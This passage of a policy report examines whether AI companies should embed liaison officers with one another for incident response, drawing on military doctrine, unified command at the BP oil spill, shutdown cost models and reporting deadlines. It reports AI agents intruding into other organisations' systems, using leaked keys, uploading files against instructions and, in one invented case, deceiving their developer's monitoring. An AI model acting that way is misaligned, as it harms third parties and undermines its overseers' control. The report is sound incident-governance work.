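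Departments that differ more usually find it harder to cooperate. The best plastics companies had strongly differentiated departments but still integrated them well, using special integrating departments. In the steadier container business, departments needed to differ less, and the more successful company managed with its ordinary hierarchy and direct contact between managers. Talking About Organizations, a podcast about classic management research, summarises the general claim that performance depends on meeting the demands for differentiation and integration that a firm's environment makes. Buteau's *Lessons from Paul R. Lawrence and Jay W. Lorsch* reports that integrators in the more successful companies owed their influence more to competence and knowledge than to formal rank.

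Ten companies are a small sample, and a comparison like this cannot establish that integration caused the better results. A bigger problem with applying the study to AI incidents is that each integrator worked within a single company. If two departments could not agree, somebody above them could decide, but nobody has that authority over both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

The study still suggests that a liaison officer might be most useful between groups with very different goals, deadlines and habits, such as a developer's research staff and a government institute. Someone who understands both could save them a lot of confusion. The security teams of two rival developers are probably much more alike. The barrier between them is mainly competition, which a liaison officer does not remove.

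There is a little experimental evidence on organisations with opposed interests. *Strategies for managing interorganizational conflict*, a laboratory study from the 1970s, had groups of three business students play a manufacturer and a wholesaler negotiating the price and quantity of a surgical instrument. The experimenters provoked conflict with false figures about what earlier groups had earned. Groups that exchanged members or received a shared goal reported less conflict than groups that did neither, but the experimenters found no specific differences in how students rated their own group and the other one. The students also had no trade secrets to lose, so the result is only mildly encouraging for AI companies.

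### Whether a telephone list would be enough

A company might reasonably object that a good telephone list would do the same job for much less money. OpenAI and Hugging Face apparently matched their investigations without any embedded staff. Covering one liaison post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four people can cover at 40 hours each, even before leave. A company that posted a liaison officer would also still need the list, because doctrine treats liaison officers as an addition to normal channels.

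Much depends on whether the caller knows what to ask. Daft and Lengel distinguish uncertainty, where people have a clear question but lack the answer, from equivocality, where people read the same situation in conflicting ways and may not know which question to ask. More data reduces uncertainty but can make equivocality worse. To resolve equivocality, people usually have to talk until they agree on what the problem is.

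The July intrusion involved both. OpenAI's 20 July query about specific credentials only had to reach the right person. On 17 July the useful question was whether the intruder was OpenAI's own, but apparently nobody at either company had thought to ask it. A longer conversation between investigators would have been more likely to raise that question than a query about one customer's data.

But a longer conversation does not require a resident officer. Daft and Lengel cite their own earlier finding that managers preferred to discuss ambiguous matters face to face and to put clear ones in writing. That was in 1984, before video calls were common, and people's preferences are only indirect evidence of what works. The Air Land Sea Application Center argued in 2003 that an officer in the building notices side remarks and body language that would be missed in a video conference. Morgan similarly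 reports that officers he met in person in Lithuania told him about problems he would never otherwise have identified. These are practitioners' judgements, and neither source compares a resident officer with a series of well-run calls.

Physical presence probably helps most when the host will show material on a screen in a secure room but won't let a copy leave, or when responders cannot trust their own communications. A team that suspects an intruder is reading its chat, for example, can talk face to face with a colleague from the other organisation. Presence also helps when a request keeps being put off, because a person at the desk is harder to ignore than an email. And it lets people get to know each other before an emergency, when nobody has time to check whether a stranger on the phone is who they claim to be.

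For most pairs of AI organisations, a regularly tested contact list is probably the better choice, as long as the person who answers can verify the caller and reach somebody with authority to act. A resident officer makes more sense where two organisations share incidents fairly often, as a developer and its testing contractor might. Others could send an officer only when a large investigation begins. This would save most of the cost, but the officer would arrive as a stranger, which is why doctrine calls for sending officers early.

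### Divided loyalty, poor selection and being bypassed

An officer who spends months with the host's staff may come to see everything their way. The Air Land Sea Application Center tells officers to keep a good relationship with the host "without assuming the perspective" of its commander and staff. To help, doctrine keeps the officer in the sender's chain of command, requires regular reports home, and advises commanders to pick someone who can keep the home unit's view while fitting into the host's team. An officer can also be disloyal to the host by gathering all the information within reach, so doctrine says officers should ask only for what they need.

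Military doctrine and the research on integrators differ on this point. Lawrence and Lorsch found that integrators worked best when their outlook lay about midway between the departments they connected. By that standard, an officer who holds firmly to the home view will be a poor go-between. The difference makes sense because an integrator serves a company that both departments belong to, while a liaison officer represents one side. Two AI companies that want a neutral go-between should therefore look for someone neither of them employs, rather than a liaison officer.

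A liaison officer posted to a rival AI company may also hope for a job offer there and so avoid asking the host awkward questions. Armies mostly don't have this problem, because one brigade cannot hire away another's liaison officer with a higher salary. The handbooks have no remedy for it. Short postings and a second reader for the reports at the officer's own company might reduce the problem.

Poor selection is a more ordinary failure. The people best suited to liaison are often the ones a commander most needs at home, so commanders are tempted to send whoever they can spare. The Air Land Sea Application Center warns that the wrong officer can harm both organisations, and recommends that the commander take part in the choice personally. Carl Stiner, the general who led the US invasion of Panama in 1989, said "you have to pick your best people". Experience and the commander's confidence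 matter more than rank, but the officer should be senior enough to deal with the host's department heads without being so senior that they might disrupt the host's staff.

An AI company would face a similar choice between an engineer who can read the logs and a manager who can phone the chief executive. Doctrine would favour the manager, because senders are supposed to choose the best overall representative even when the host asks for a particular technical skill. But during an intrusion, an officer who doesn't recognise a hostname would miss a lot, so sending both may be safer.

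Good advice on selecting liaison officers has not fixed the problem. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Commander and Staff Guide to Liaison Function* (2019), issued two decades after the first handbook, describes continuing "significant issues" with how the Army selects, trains and uses them. If the Army still struggles despite having written doctrine and formal courses, AI companies should expect to make mistakes with their first few postings.

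The third failure is that people work around the officer. Sometimes the host keeps the officer out of important meetings, and sometimes the officer's own colleagues forget that the post exists. When staff officers from Morgan's headquarters first visited Lithuania, some said it would have been useful to know weeks earlier that they had liaison officers there. The Air Land Sea Application Center tries to prevent exclusion by the host by making one senior member of the host's staff responsible for the officer's access. If that fails, the officer should report home immediately and, if possible, suggest a solution. Morgan's single recipient for all reports would ensure that at least one person at home knew the officer was there.

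The two staffs can contact each other directly without this being a sign of failure. Under doctrine, an operations chief with a question about an order should call the counterpart who must carry it out rather than go through the liaison officer, who only needs to hear about the call afterwards. Engineers at two AI organisations could likewise compare log entries directly and copy in the liaison officer so that someone notices if replies stop.

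## Making decisions without a shared chain of command

Engineers at two companies can usually compare log entries with little more than a manager's informal approval. Switching off a system that trains a model or serves customers is a bigger decision, and a liaison officer from another company can only request it.

Emergency services distinguish command from coordination. The ICS Resource Center defines command as directing or controlling people and equipment under explicit legal, agency or delegated authority. Coordination means analysing the situation and presenting workable options to whoever holds that authority. Coordinators do not dispatch people unless an organisation has delegated limited powers of command to them. Hugging Face's security staff exercise command when they cancel a stolen credential on their own site, but they are coordinating when they ask OpenAI to stop an agent,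 even if the request is urgent.

### How a unified command works

According to FEMA's *Unified Command*, emergency services set up a unified command when no organisation has the authority or the resources to manage an incident alone. A unified command has no single commander. The model is starting to be used for computer incidents too. For example, the U.S. Coast Guard (2025) added an annex on cyber response to its incident management handbook.

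The first step is to decide which organisations belong to the unified command. The National Response Team's *Unified Command Technical Assistance Document* (2007), guidance from the 16 US federal agencies that plan for oil and chemical spills, says a member organisation should have legal responsibility for part of the incident and the money to take part. Its representative should be able to make decisions at any hour and commit the organisation's people and funds. Shell IMH Navigator's *Unified Command Organization*, a page from the oil company's handbook, has the same requirement for company representatives. At an oil spill, the members are usually a federal coordinator, a state coordinator, a local incident commander and the "responsible party", the company legally answerable for the spill.

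At the first meeting, members first set priorities, then tell one another what they can do and what limits them, agree on common objectives, adopt an overall strategy and choose a spokesperson. A planning chief then compiles one action plan for the next working period, and the members approve it. An operations chief, normally from the organisation with the most jurisdiction over the incident, directs the work on the ground.

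If OpenAI and Hugging Face had formed a unified command on 20 July, they might have agreed to cancel every stolen credential by a set hour, preserve both companies' logs and look for other victims. Each would still have made the decisions about its own systems, with OpenAI choosing whether to end its test runs and Hugging Face choosing which accounts to close. Their representatives would still have answered to their own employers.

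According to the National Response Team, members can usually settle a disagreement by talking through the underlying issue. If they can't, they normally defer to the member whose organisation has primary jurisdiction over that issue, or refer it to a standing regional body of federal and state agencies.

This rule helps much less when one AI company asks another to switch off a system and the other refuses. The company that runs the system has the best claim to jurisdiction over it, so under the rule the decision returns to the company that refused. The two companies also have no standing body above them to which they could refer the dispute.

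### What made BP cooperate in 2010

Oil spills are a useful test of unified command because the company responsible sits in the command alongside government officials who may later penalise it. The largest test came after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. The BP well beneath it leaked until 15 July and released an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil.

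BP's staff worked throughout the response. According to *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a staff draft from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, most Coast Guard responders at one command post had a BP counterpart, and in some teams a Coast Guard member reported to a BP employee. But federal rules gave the federal coordinator, a Coast Guard officer, the final say in any conflict. The Clean Water Act also let the government direct BP's work and make BP pay for it. "We have the authority to direct", Admiral Thad Allen, who led the national response, told reporters that May, according to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine.

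The government used that authority. Allen wrote in the U.S. Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010) that he had issued BP 17 directives aimed at stopping the flow of oil and gas. On 8 June the federal coordinator gave BP 72 hours to submit a plan for collecting the oil escaping from the well. A team of federal scientists led by Steven Chu, the energy secretary, eventually gained a veto over BP's plans for controlling the well.

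But legal power gave the government little practical control in the first weeks. The wellhead was 5,000 feet under water, and BP controlled both the robots that could reach it and the ships above. The Coast Guard knew how to clean oil off the surface but had little expertise in deep wells. Some of its responders told the National Commission's staff that they had been more like observers of BP's early efforts. One said that BP spent five days trying to activate a failed safety valve before serious work began on a containment dome.

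Allen insisted that BP never directed or oversaw the response. The staff's account of the early weeks is probably closer to the truth, because Allen was reporting on his own work and responders had little to gain from calling themselves observers. The government's legal powers over BP were much the same in April as in July, but its practical control grew because Chu's scientists came to understand the well, BP's first attempts failed and the White House asked the scientists to take a larger role.

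Even then, being in BP's building did not guarantee coordination. Oil & Gas Journal's *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well oil spill* reports that the scientists had no formal role in the unified command and worked 15 floors away from other federal officials at BP's Houston headquarters. An employee of the offshore drilling regulator who spent over two months there said he never dealt with them and had no idea what they were working on. An AI company could make the same mistake by giving a visiting officer a desk but leaving them out of the meetings where people decide what to stop.

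BP had its own reasons to stop the leak. The law made it pay for the cleanup and exposed it to a civil penalty of $1,000 for every barrel spilled, or $3,000 for gross negligence. BP would almost certainly have tried to close the well without being ordered to, so orders mattered more where its interests differed from the public's.

The size of the leak was one such issue. A penalty charged by the barrel gives a company a reason to stop the oil, but also to understate how much is escaping. BP's early estimate was 1,000 barrels a day. On 28 April government scientists raised the figure to 5,000, a difference worth $4 million a day at the lower penalty rate. The final estimate implies an average of more than 50,000. These figures don't prove that BP deliberately understated the flow, but BP controlled the access that independent scientists needed to measure it. The National Commission's staff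 suggested that the government may have had particular reason to rely on its own or independent scientists for this number.

We can't tell from one spill how much of BP's cooperation came from the government's power to give orders and how much from the prospect of paying for the damage. Rival AI companies can't give each other orders, and unless a contract or court requires it, one may pay little for damage it does to the other. But a rival developer would probably understand the other company's systems quite well, an advantage the Coast Guard lacked. Chu's team needed weeks to learn enough to challenge BP. An experienced engineer from Anthropic could ask OpenAI good questions on the first day, though she would have no right to an answer.

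Legal authority also failed to secure cooperation from the states. After about 11 days, Louisiana's governor removed the state's designated representative in the command and took the role himself. Nobody else could then speak for the state, so every decision had to go through the governor's office, which slowed the response. One state official, shown a response plan with his signature on it, reportedly said "I didn't sign that". The Coast Guard responder who told the story took him to mean that nobody had properly explained the plan to him.

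Relations with local officials improved after the Coast Guard assigned senior officers as liaisons to Louisiana's parishes and to coastal counties in other states. The National Commission's staff thought that assigning them earlier might have helped. This is the most encouraging evidence for liaison officers from the spill, but it concerns local governments that felt ignored, and it doesn't show whether a liaison officer could have persuaded BP to do something expensive.

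### Three levels of delegated authority

Louisiana's experience shows why a representative needs some power to decide, but emergency services don't normally give that power to their own liaison officers. Lane Community College's *Liaison Officer*, a page for a hazardous materials team, describes the post as a conduit for information and assistance, without authority to decide what any organisation contributes. An officer whom one AI company sends to another would need more authority, at least for steps that cannot wait for a meeting.

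According to FEMA's *Lesson 3 Overview*, when a senior official delegates authority to an incident commander, the delegation should cover legal and financial limits, reporting requirements, the organisation's priorities and plans for handling public information, and the conditions for ending the authority. FEMA's sample form also names a stand-in for when the senior official is unavailable. The senior official remains ultimately responsible for the incident.

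A company could adapt this for a liaison officer by sorting decisions into three levels. The grant below is for an officer company B has posted to company A, and its times and sums are illustrative.

| Level | What B's officer may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Call out B's on-call team; tell B's staff to preserve logs; pause a workload on an agreed list for up to 30 minutes | Cost to B of no more than $20,000 per incident; officer reports the action to B within 15 minutes |
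| After a call | Stop a workload for longer; stop one that is not on the list; commit B's engineers to a joint investigation | A named executive, or a named deputy, must answer within 30 minutes |
| Never | Give orders to A's staff; admit liability or promise compensation; hand over B's models; agree to delete evidence; waive a legal duty to report | No exceptions, even if A's staff press for one |

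The hardest part to draft is what happens if neither the executive nor the deputy answers. Treating silence as refusal lets an executive block a request by not answering the phone, but treating it as consent might let the officer shut down something important because both people were on a flight. A sensible default depends on how easily B can undo the action. Developers regularly save the state of a training run and can usually restart it from there, so it could be reasonable to treat silence as consent to extend a pause. Stopping a service that a hospital is using could itself cause harm, so silence should probably count as refusal.

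B also has to tell its own on-call staff what authority it has given the officer. Otherwise, an engineer who gets a call at 3 a.m. from a colleague at a rival's office will want to check with a manager, and the officer won't be able to act alone in practice. B may be wise to show A the three levels but not the spending limit, since A could split a large request into several small ones to stay under it.

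The grant should remain valid after a change of job. When Allen left his post as head of the Coast Guard on 25 May 2010, in the middle of the spill, he lost the legal powers that came with it. The homeland security secretary restored his power to direct BP's removal of the oil, but not his separate power to issue administrative orders. He would have had to rely on the federal coordinator to issue those. AI companies reorganise often, so B should check the named executive and deputy whenever either changes jobs.

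### When B's best choice is not the best choice overall

Even an officer with broad authority works for a company that may prefer to keep its systems running. Suppose organisation A is under attack and asks organisation B to stop a workload that may be the source. The probability that the workload is responsible is p = 0.1. If it is responsible and B lets it run, A loses L = $5 million. Stopping it costs B $200,000 (C), whether or not it is responsible.

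The expected loss from carrying on is p × L, or $500,000. Stopping costs $200,000, so it leaves the two companies together $300,000 better off on average.

B, however, may bear only part of the loss. Say its share is s = 0.2, counting everything it expects to pay A and any damage to its own business. Its expected loss is then s × p × L, or $100,000. Stopping costs twice that, so B carries on. At this level of suspicion, B would stop only if its share exceeded C ÷ (p × L), which is 0.4.

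A liaison officer can improve the estimate of p. For example, B's officer at A might recognise a hostname in A's logs as one of B's own, or find an innocent explanation for the traffic. The table shows how B's decision changes with the evidence while B's share of the loss stays at 0.2.

| Chance that B is responsible (p) | Expected loss overall | B's own expected loss | Best overall | B's choice |
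|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | $100,000 | $20,000 | Carry on | Carry on |
| 0.1 | $500,000 | $100,000 | Stop | Carry on |
| 0.5 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Stop | Stop |

With these numbers, stopping is best overall whenever p is above 0.04, but B stops only when p is above 0.2. Between those values, the companies can agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to stop. More discussion will not help unless it turns up new facts. If B's share of the loss were below 0.04, it would not stop even if certain that its system was responsible, because it would expect to lose less than $200,000 by continuing.

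A quick check is often better than arguing about a shutdown. Suppose the damage builds up evenly during the attack, and B needs a tenth of the attack's duration to find out for certain whether its workload is responsible. The expected damage during the check is $50,000. B then stops only if the answer is yes, which adds an expected $20,000. The total of $70,000 is far below the $200,000 cost of stopping at once. B also gains, because its own expected cost falls from $100,000 to $30,000. If the check would take more than 36% of the attack's duration, stopping first is better overall.

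A liaison officer would probably be most valuable here. A has a reason to exaggerate its suspicions, because it bears 80% of the loss and none of the cost of stopping. B knows this and may discount whatever A tells it. B can more easily believe its own employee, who is looking at A's evidence in A's building.

But the officer cannot influence s, B's share of the loss. To change that share, or to make it matter less, the companies or the law would have to change the consequences B faces for refusing.

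A contract could make B pay at least 40% of A's loss if B's system turned out to be responsible. But companies usually want to cap such payments, and in this example any cap below $2 million would leave B's share under the threshold unless B also expected other losses from the attack.

Liability law could have the same effect, but only to the extent that B expects a court to enforce it. If the law made B pay for everything, but A had only a one-in-five chance of proving its case, B's expected share would still be 0.2. Liability can also discourage companies from sharing accurate evidence. BP's penalties gave it a reason to understate the flow of oil, and an AI company facing a $5 million claim would have a similar reason to withhold its logs. Higher liability therefore works better if someone independent can examine the logs.

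A prior promise to stop could add a penalty for refusing, though it would not change B's share of the loss. In this example, a contractual penalty above $100,000 would be enough to make B stop. The promise should name the evidence that triggers it, such as two matching indicators, or the companies will spend the first hour disputing p. The shutdown promise in the Paris call has no clear means of enforcement.

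The companies could also share the cost of false alarms. FEMA notes that reimbursement is a common term in the mutual aid agreements under which emergency services lend each other people and equipment. A could promise to repay B's $200,000 if the workload turned out to be harmless. B would then pay for stopping only if its system was responsible, so its expected cost would fall to $20,000 and it would stop. A would expect to pay $180,000, much less than the $400,000 it would otherwise expect to lose. A would also have a reason not to ask lightly, since a request would be worth making only when p was above about 0.05. However, somebody would have to decide afterwards whether the workload was harmless. B holds most of the evidence and would gain $200,000 from a finding that it was, so the companies would need to agree on an outside investigator in advance.

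The example assumes that B cares only about money. Companies also care about their reputations, and many engineers would want to stop an attack on strangers regardless of the financial consequences. But if A and B are rivals, B might gain customers from A's troubles, which would make its effective share of the loss even smaller. B can guard against that temptation by making its promise before it knows who will need it, and by letting its officer order a short pause without approval. The officer could then stop the workload for half an hour before anyone at B had time to work out whether B would benefit from A's losses.

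## Working across different incident procedures and reporting deadlines

Before a liaison officer can get a system paused, both companies have to accept that something serious is happening. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the company later said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The wiki's owner could reasonably have called it a hijacking.

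Two companies could disagree in the same way about a more urgent event. Suppose a developer's agent uses a leaked password to open a customer's account at a model host. The developer's researchers might file this as misalignment (a model behaving in a way its developer did not intend) and study it for weeks. The host's security team would call it a compromised account, cancel the password that night and look for others. If the developer emails the host about "a misalignment finding", the host's on-call engineer may leave it until Monday.

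Even within one company, it can be unclear how to classify an incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties on severe risks, describes separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. An agent's intrusion into another company's systems could fall under both. After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI conceded that the behaviour of agents does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

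### Capability thresholds and severity levels

AI companies publish a lot about their capability thresholds, the points at which a model could do something newly dangerous, but much less about how they assign severity levels, which describe how bad an actual incident is.

OpenAI sorts models into three tiers by their ability to assist with or carry out cyber attacks. A Tier 1 model gives about as much help as public sources, or assists with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given a general goal. The tiers are meant to help OpenAI judge the risk of severe harm, including a single incident that kills more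 than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

A model's tier is a poor guide to the severity of an incident. A Tier 3 model might only leave a note on a public web page, while a Tier 1 model with a leaked password could delete a hospital's records. If a developer tells a model host that a Tier 3 model was involved, the host knows to search widely for traces, because the intruder may have used flaws nobody knew about, but it still doesn't know whether the intruder took anything.

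OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also tracks capabilities, and the company acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise tie safeguards to what a model could do. None of these is a scale for grading incidents, so a liaison officer would have to ask each company how it grades them.

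OpenAI's plan for AI safety incidents includes a procedure for determining severity, but the company's governance framework doesn't reproduce the scale. One level is publicly known from an incident in April 2026, when agents working together on a spreadsheet uploaded it to a public file-hosting service, although OpenAI had told them to use only local files. OpenAI's expanded monitoring now treats this type of incident as "P0", the highest priority, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report. An outsider can't tell from one example where P0 begins or whether the German wiki would now qualify.

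### What OpenAI changed after July

In its August technical report, OpenAI said it was centralising its incident response and adding a procedure for misalignment to its existing safety plan. The procedure is supposed to set out which behaviour staff must escalate, how an alert moves up the company, which teams must take part, and who may make the major decisions. Those decisions include pausing or ending the activity, isolating systems, notifying affected organisations and approving a restart.

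The escalation triggers will cover attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security controls. If OpenAI had used them in June, the message board that responders found on 27 June should have counted as unauthorised coordination, and somebody more senior might have decided whether to let the test continue. But OpenAI was still developing the triggers, and although it listed the new procedure under "changes made", it described most of it in the future tense.

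A liaison officer would most need to know who has the authority to make each decision. Knowing who at OpenAI can notify another company, and who can end a training run, can save a lot of time. OpenAI has published the categories of decision but not who makes them.

On 16 September, OpenAI announced in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* that it would regularly publish reports on misalignment, and released six that day. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the process. Any employee may flag a case, which safety and alignment teams then review. If they judge it ready for disclosure, OpenAI will publish it within six business days, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer, and these generally include complex cases that involve other organisations. An employee who is overruled can appeal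 to senior leadership.

The Hugging Face intrusion would have gone on the slowest track, as CNA reported. The delay is sensible for publication, because details of a flaw could help other attackers before the affected company has fixed it. OpenAI may also issue a first notice before it finishes investigating. But the people affected need a private warning much sooner than the public needs a report.

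In one of the six cases, a model searching for earnings data on 15 May found API keys, which are passwords for software, in public code repositories. One key worked and gave the model access to some metadata. According to Mediafax, OpenAI discovered this ten days later but did not publish it until September, almost four months after the discovery. The owner of an exposed key should not have to learn from a public report that it needs replacing.

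Only OpenAI's employees also seem to have the right to flag a case. An agreement to host a liaison officer or secondee should therefore specify whether that person can use the same channel and appeal process.

### Three laws and codes with different clocks

Procedures differ most visibly in their legal deadlines. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers can sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

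| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act, New York | The developer determines that a critical safety incident occurred | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer becomes aware of the incident | Deadlines include 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |

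The California entries come from the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note on the version signed on 27 March, confirms the 72-hour deadline. The information on when the 72 hours start comes from Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which predates that version, so companies should check the final wording. The European deadlines come from The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

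Both states also have a faster rule for emergencies. If a developer finds that a critical safety incident could imminently kill or seriously injure someone, it has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. It doesn't have to finish investigating before it reports to the state, because it can amend that report later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes for New York.

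An invented incident shows how far apart reporting deadlines can fall. On Monday 1 March 2027, an agent doing a routine coding task breaks into a model host and copies private code. The agent runs on a model that its developer sells in the United States and Europe. At 10 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, the developer recognises one of its hostnames in the host's logs. At 10 a.m. on Tuesday 9 March, an internal review finds that the agent had got round the developer's monitoring by deceiving the developer, in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe. The developer concludes that this was a critical safety incident.

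| Rule | Likely start of the clock | Report due by |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 4 March | 9 March |
| RAISE Act | 9 March, 10 a.m. | 12 March, 10 a.m. |
| SB 53 | 9 March, or 4 March on a stricter reading of "discovering" | 24 March, or 19 March |

The European report is due on the same day the developer decides that the American rules apply. If the review also found that the agent had altered software that a hospital uses to calculate drug doses, the developer would have to alert an appropriate authority in the United States by 10 a.m. on 10 March, before either state report was due.

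Without the deception, the developer might have had nothing to report to either state. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to events that cause harm. Under SB 53, for instance, loss of control over a model counts when it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that injures nobody could be an emergency for the host and still fall outside the definition. The Next Web pointed out that the German wiki doesn't fit the European categories well either.

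None of the three deadlines requires the developer to tell the host. If the agent had broken into a second host that hadn't noticed, the developer could meet all three without telling that host, unless a contract or a data breach law required a warning. California's reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It doesn't cover the stolen password or the hostname that another victim would need.

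The reports are also mostly confidential. California exempts them from its public records law, and New York has a similar exemption, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Officials may pass them to other parts of government. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027 but will contain only anonymised and combined information. Confidentiality protects companies that report honestly, but it also means that other companies can't rely on the state to warn them.

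Liaison officers could complicate legal reporting deadlines that start when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. If a developer's officer sees evidence of a break-in at a host on Monday and tells the developer's lawyers on Thursday, a regulator might argue that the developer became aware on Monday. Requiring the officer to report anything that might be an incident within an hour, and having a lawyer on call to decide which deadlines it starts, is better than telling the officer not to look too closely, which would defeat the purpose of the posting.

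### The Medicare portal and the time before discovery

On 10 September 2026, OpenAI notified Services Australia of the intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 84 days after OpenAI's agent gained access on 18 June.

If OpenAI discovered the access in August, between 44 and 74 days had already passed. No reporting deadline could have helped during that time, because each starts only when the developer knows something. An Australian liaison officer at OpenAI would also have had nothing to pass on. Better monitoring might have shortened this part of the delay, as might an alert from the portal's operators if they had noticed the access.

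The other 10 to 40 days were within OpenAI's control. OpenAI would have met California's 15-day deadline only if it had made the discovery on or after 26 August. With any discovery date in August, it would have missed a five-day limit, or a 72-hour limit that started on the day of discovery. This comparison overstates how much the deadlines would have helped, because a report to the Californian or EU authorities would not by itself have reached the Australian government. The access also might not have counted as a critical safety incident, because it involved no individual medical records.

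A liaison officer or a named contact could have helped in these last weeks. OpenAI may have wanted to understand the access fully before telling a government about it, and its lawyers may have been unsure which agency to approach. Someone who knew Services Australia could have given OpenAI the agency's telephone number and explained that it would rather have an incomplete warning on the first day than a complete account weeks later. But a company that sends its agents onto the internet may reach thousands of organisations, and it can't exchange officers with all of them. For most, the practical remedy is an internal rule requiring the developer to warn the owner of an affected system within a fixed time, however it classifies the incident.

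### Translating terms and rehearsing the call

Where an AI company does keep a liaison officer with another organisation, the officer could prepare for these differences by turning the procedures and report formats that the two sides exchange into a translation table. The labels and times below are invented because the companies' full severity scales aren't public.

| Event | Developer's label | Model host's label | What both agree to do |
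|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads a public page it was told to avoid | Low-level misalignment | Ordinary traffic | Mention it at the weekly call |
| Agent uses a leaked password for a customer's account | Misalignment, medium priority | Compromised account, high | Phone the host's on-call team within an hour; host cancels the password |
| Agent runs commands on the host's servers | Security incident, highest priority | Intrusion, highest | Wake both incident leads within 15 minutes; developer stops the agents |
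| Host finds traces that may be the developer's | No label until someone confirms the match | Unattributed attack | Compare hostnames and account names within two hours |

The last column matters most because companies that have agreed on what to do about an event don't have to agree on what to call it. The bottom row matters because neither company's scale is likely to cover an event that one of them hasn't yet recognised as its own. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in roughly that position on 17 July.

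A table like this goes out of date quickly. OpenAI announced changes to its response process in August and to its disclosure process in September, so an officer who finished a table in July would have had to revise it twice by autumn. Each company should have to tell the officer when it changes a severity level.

The officer also needs to know whom to contact at any hour. OpenAI says that responding to misbehaving agents can require specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training (refining a model after its initial training). An outside caller would most likely reach only the security desk. The officer can give another company's security team a dedicated line, which is missing from the channels in OpenAI's public description of how it learns of possible safety incidents. Those channels include support tickets, reporting forms, regulators and the press.

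A joint rehearsal would show whether any of this works, and a simple one might take an hour. The host's team receives a fictional hostname from an attack log, the developer's team receives an alert about odd traffic, and neither knows what the other has. Someone records how long the teams take to share this information and to reach a person by phone who can stop the agents. The lawyers should take part, because a lawyer who first sees the disclosure rules during a real intrusion may need a day to approve them.

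The companies should then repeat the exercise at 3 a.m., without warning and with the officer on leave. If the teams manage just as well, the table and the contact list are enough, and the companies may not need a resident officer. If the teams fail, the companies will know which call went unanswered.

### Whether common procedures would replace the officer

If every company used the same terms and severity levels, nobody would have to translate them. Governments and companies have started to propose parts of such a system. At a virtual meeting involving the European Commission and 22 countries on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), participating countries would agree on common incident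 categories and on what information to share, then try exchanging it securely before considering anything larger.

Wong compared the idea with aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents, and noted that near misses with AI may not trigger existing reporting rules. The pilot could therefore collect events like the takeover of the German wiki. As proposed, it would mainly help countries learn from incidents afterwards, so an urgent problem such as a stolen password would need a faster route than an exchange between governments.

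OpenAI said in September that it was working on proposed ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US federal government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. A federal notification system could simplify the state deadlines. Under SB 53, California may designate a federal standard that is at least as strict as its own, even if that standard doesn't require a report to California. Once California had done so, a developer that chose to follow the federal standard would not have to send California a separate report. New York would still have its own rule unless it made a similar allowance.

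OpenAI also wants to work with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators to develop more objective criteria for disclosure. Common criteria would make it harder for a company to decide after the fact that an embarrassing event didn't need to be disclosed. But they might slow the company down if staff spend the first day arguing about whether an event meets them.

Even with a perfect common severity scale, organisations would still rate some incidents differently, and each would be right for its own purposes. A stolen password may be a minor event for a developer running thousands of agents but an emergency for the host whose customers it exposes. It may be more useful to agree on a single trigger that requires a phone call, such as any sign that an agent has entered somebody else's system without permission.

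American emergency agencies share the Incident Command System, with its standard titles and forms, but they still appoint liaison officers and send representatives to one another. This is some evidence that shared procedures don't remove the need for liaison officers. However, their incidents can involve dozens of agencies, many of which rarely work together, so two AI companies with a shared trigger and a tested contact list may need much less liaison. An officer would still be useful when the evidence is ambiguous and someone has to persuade an engineer to check an odd hostname that night.

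## What embedded staff may see and pass on

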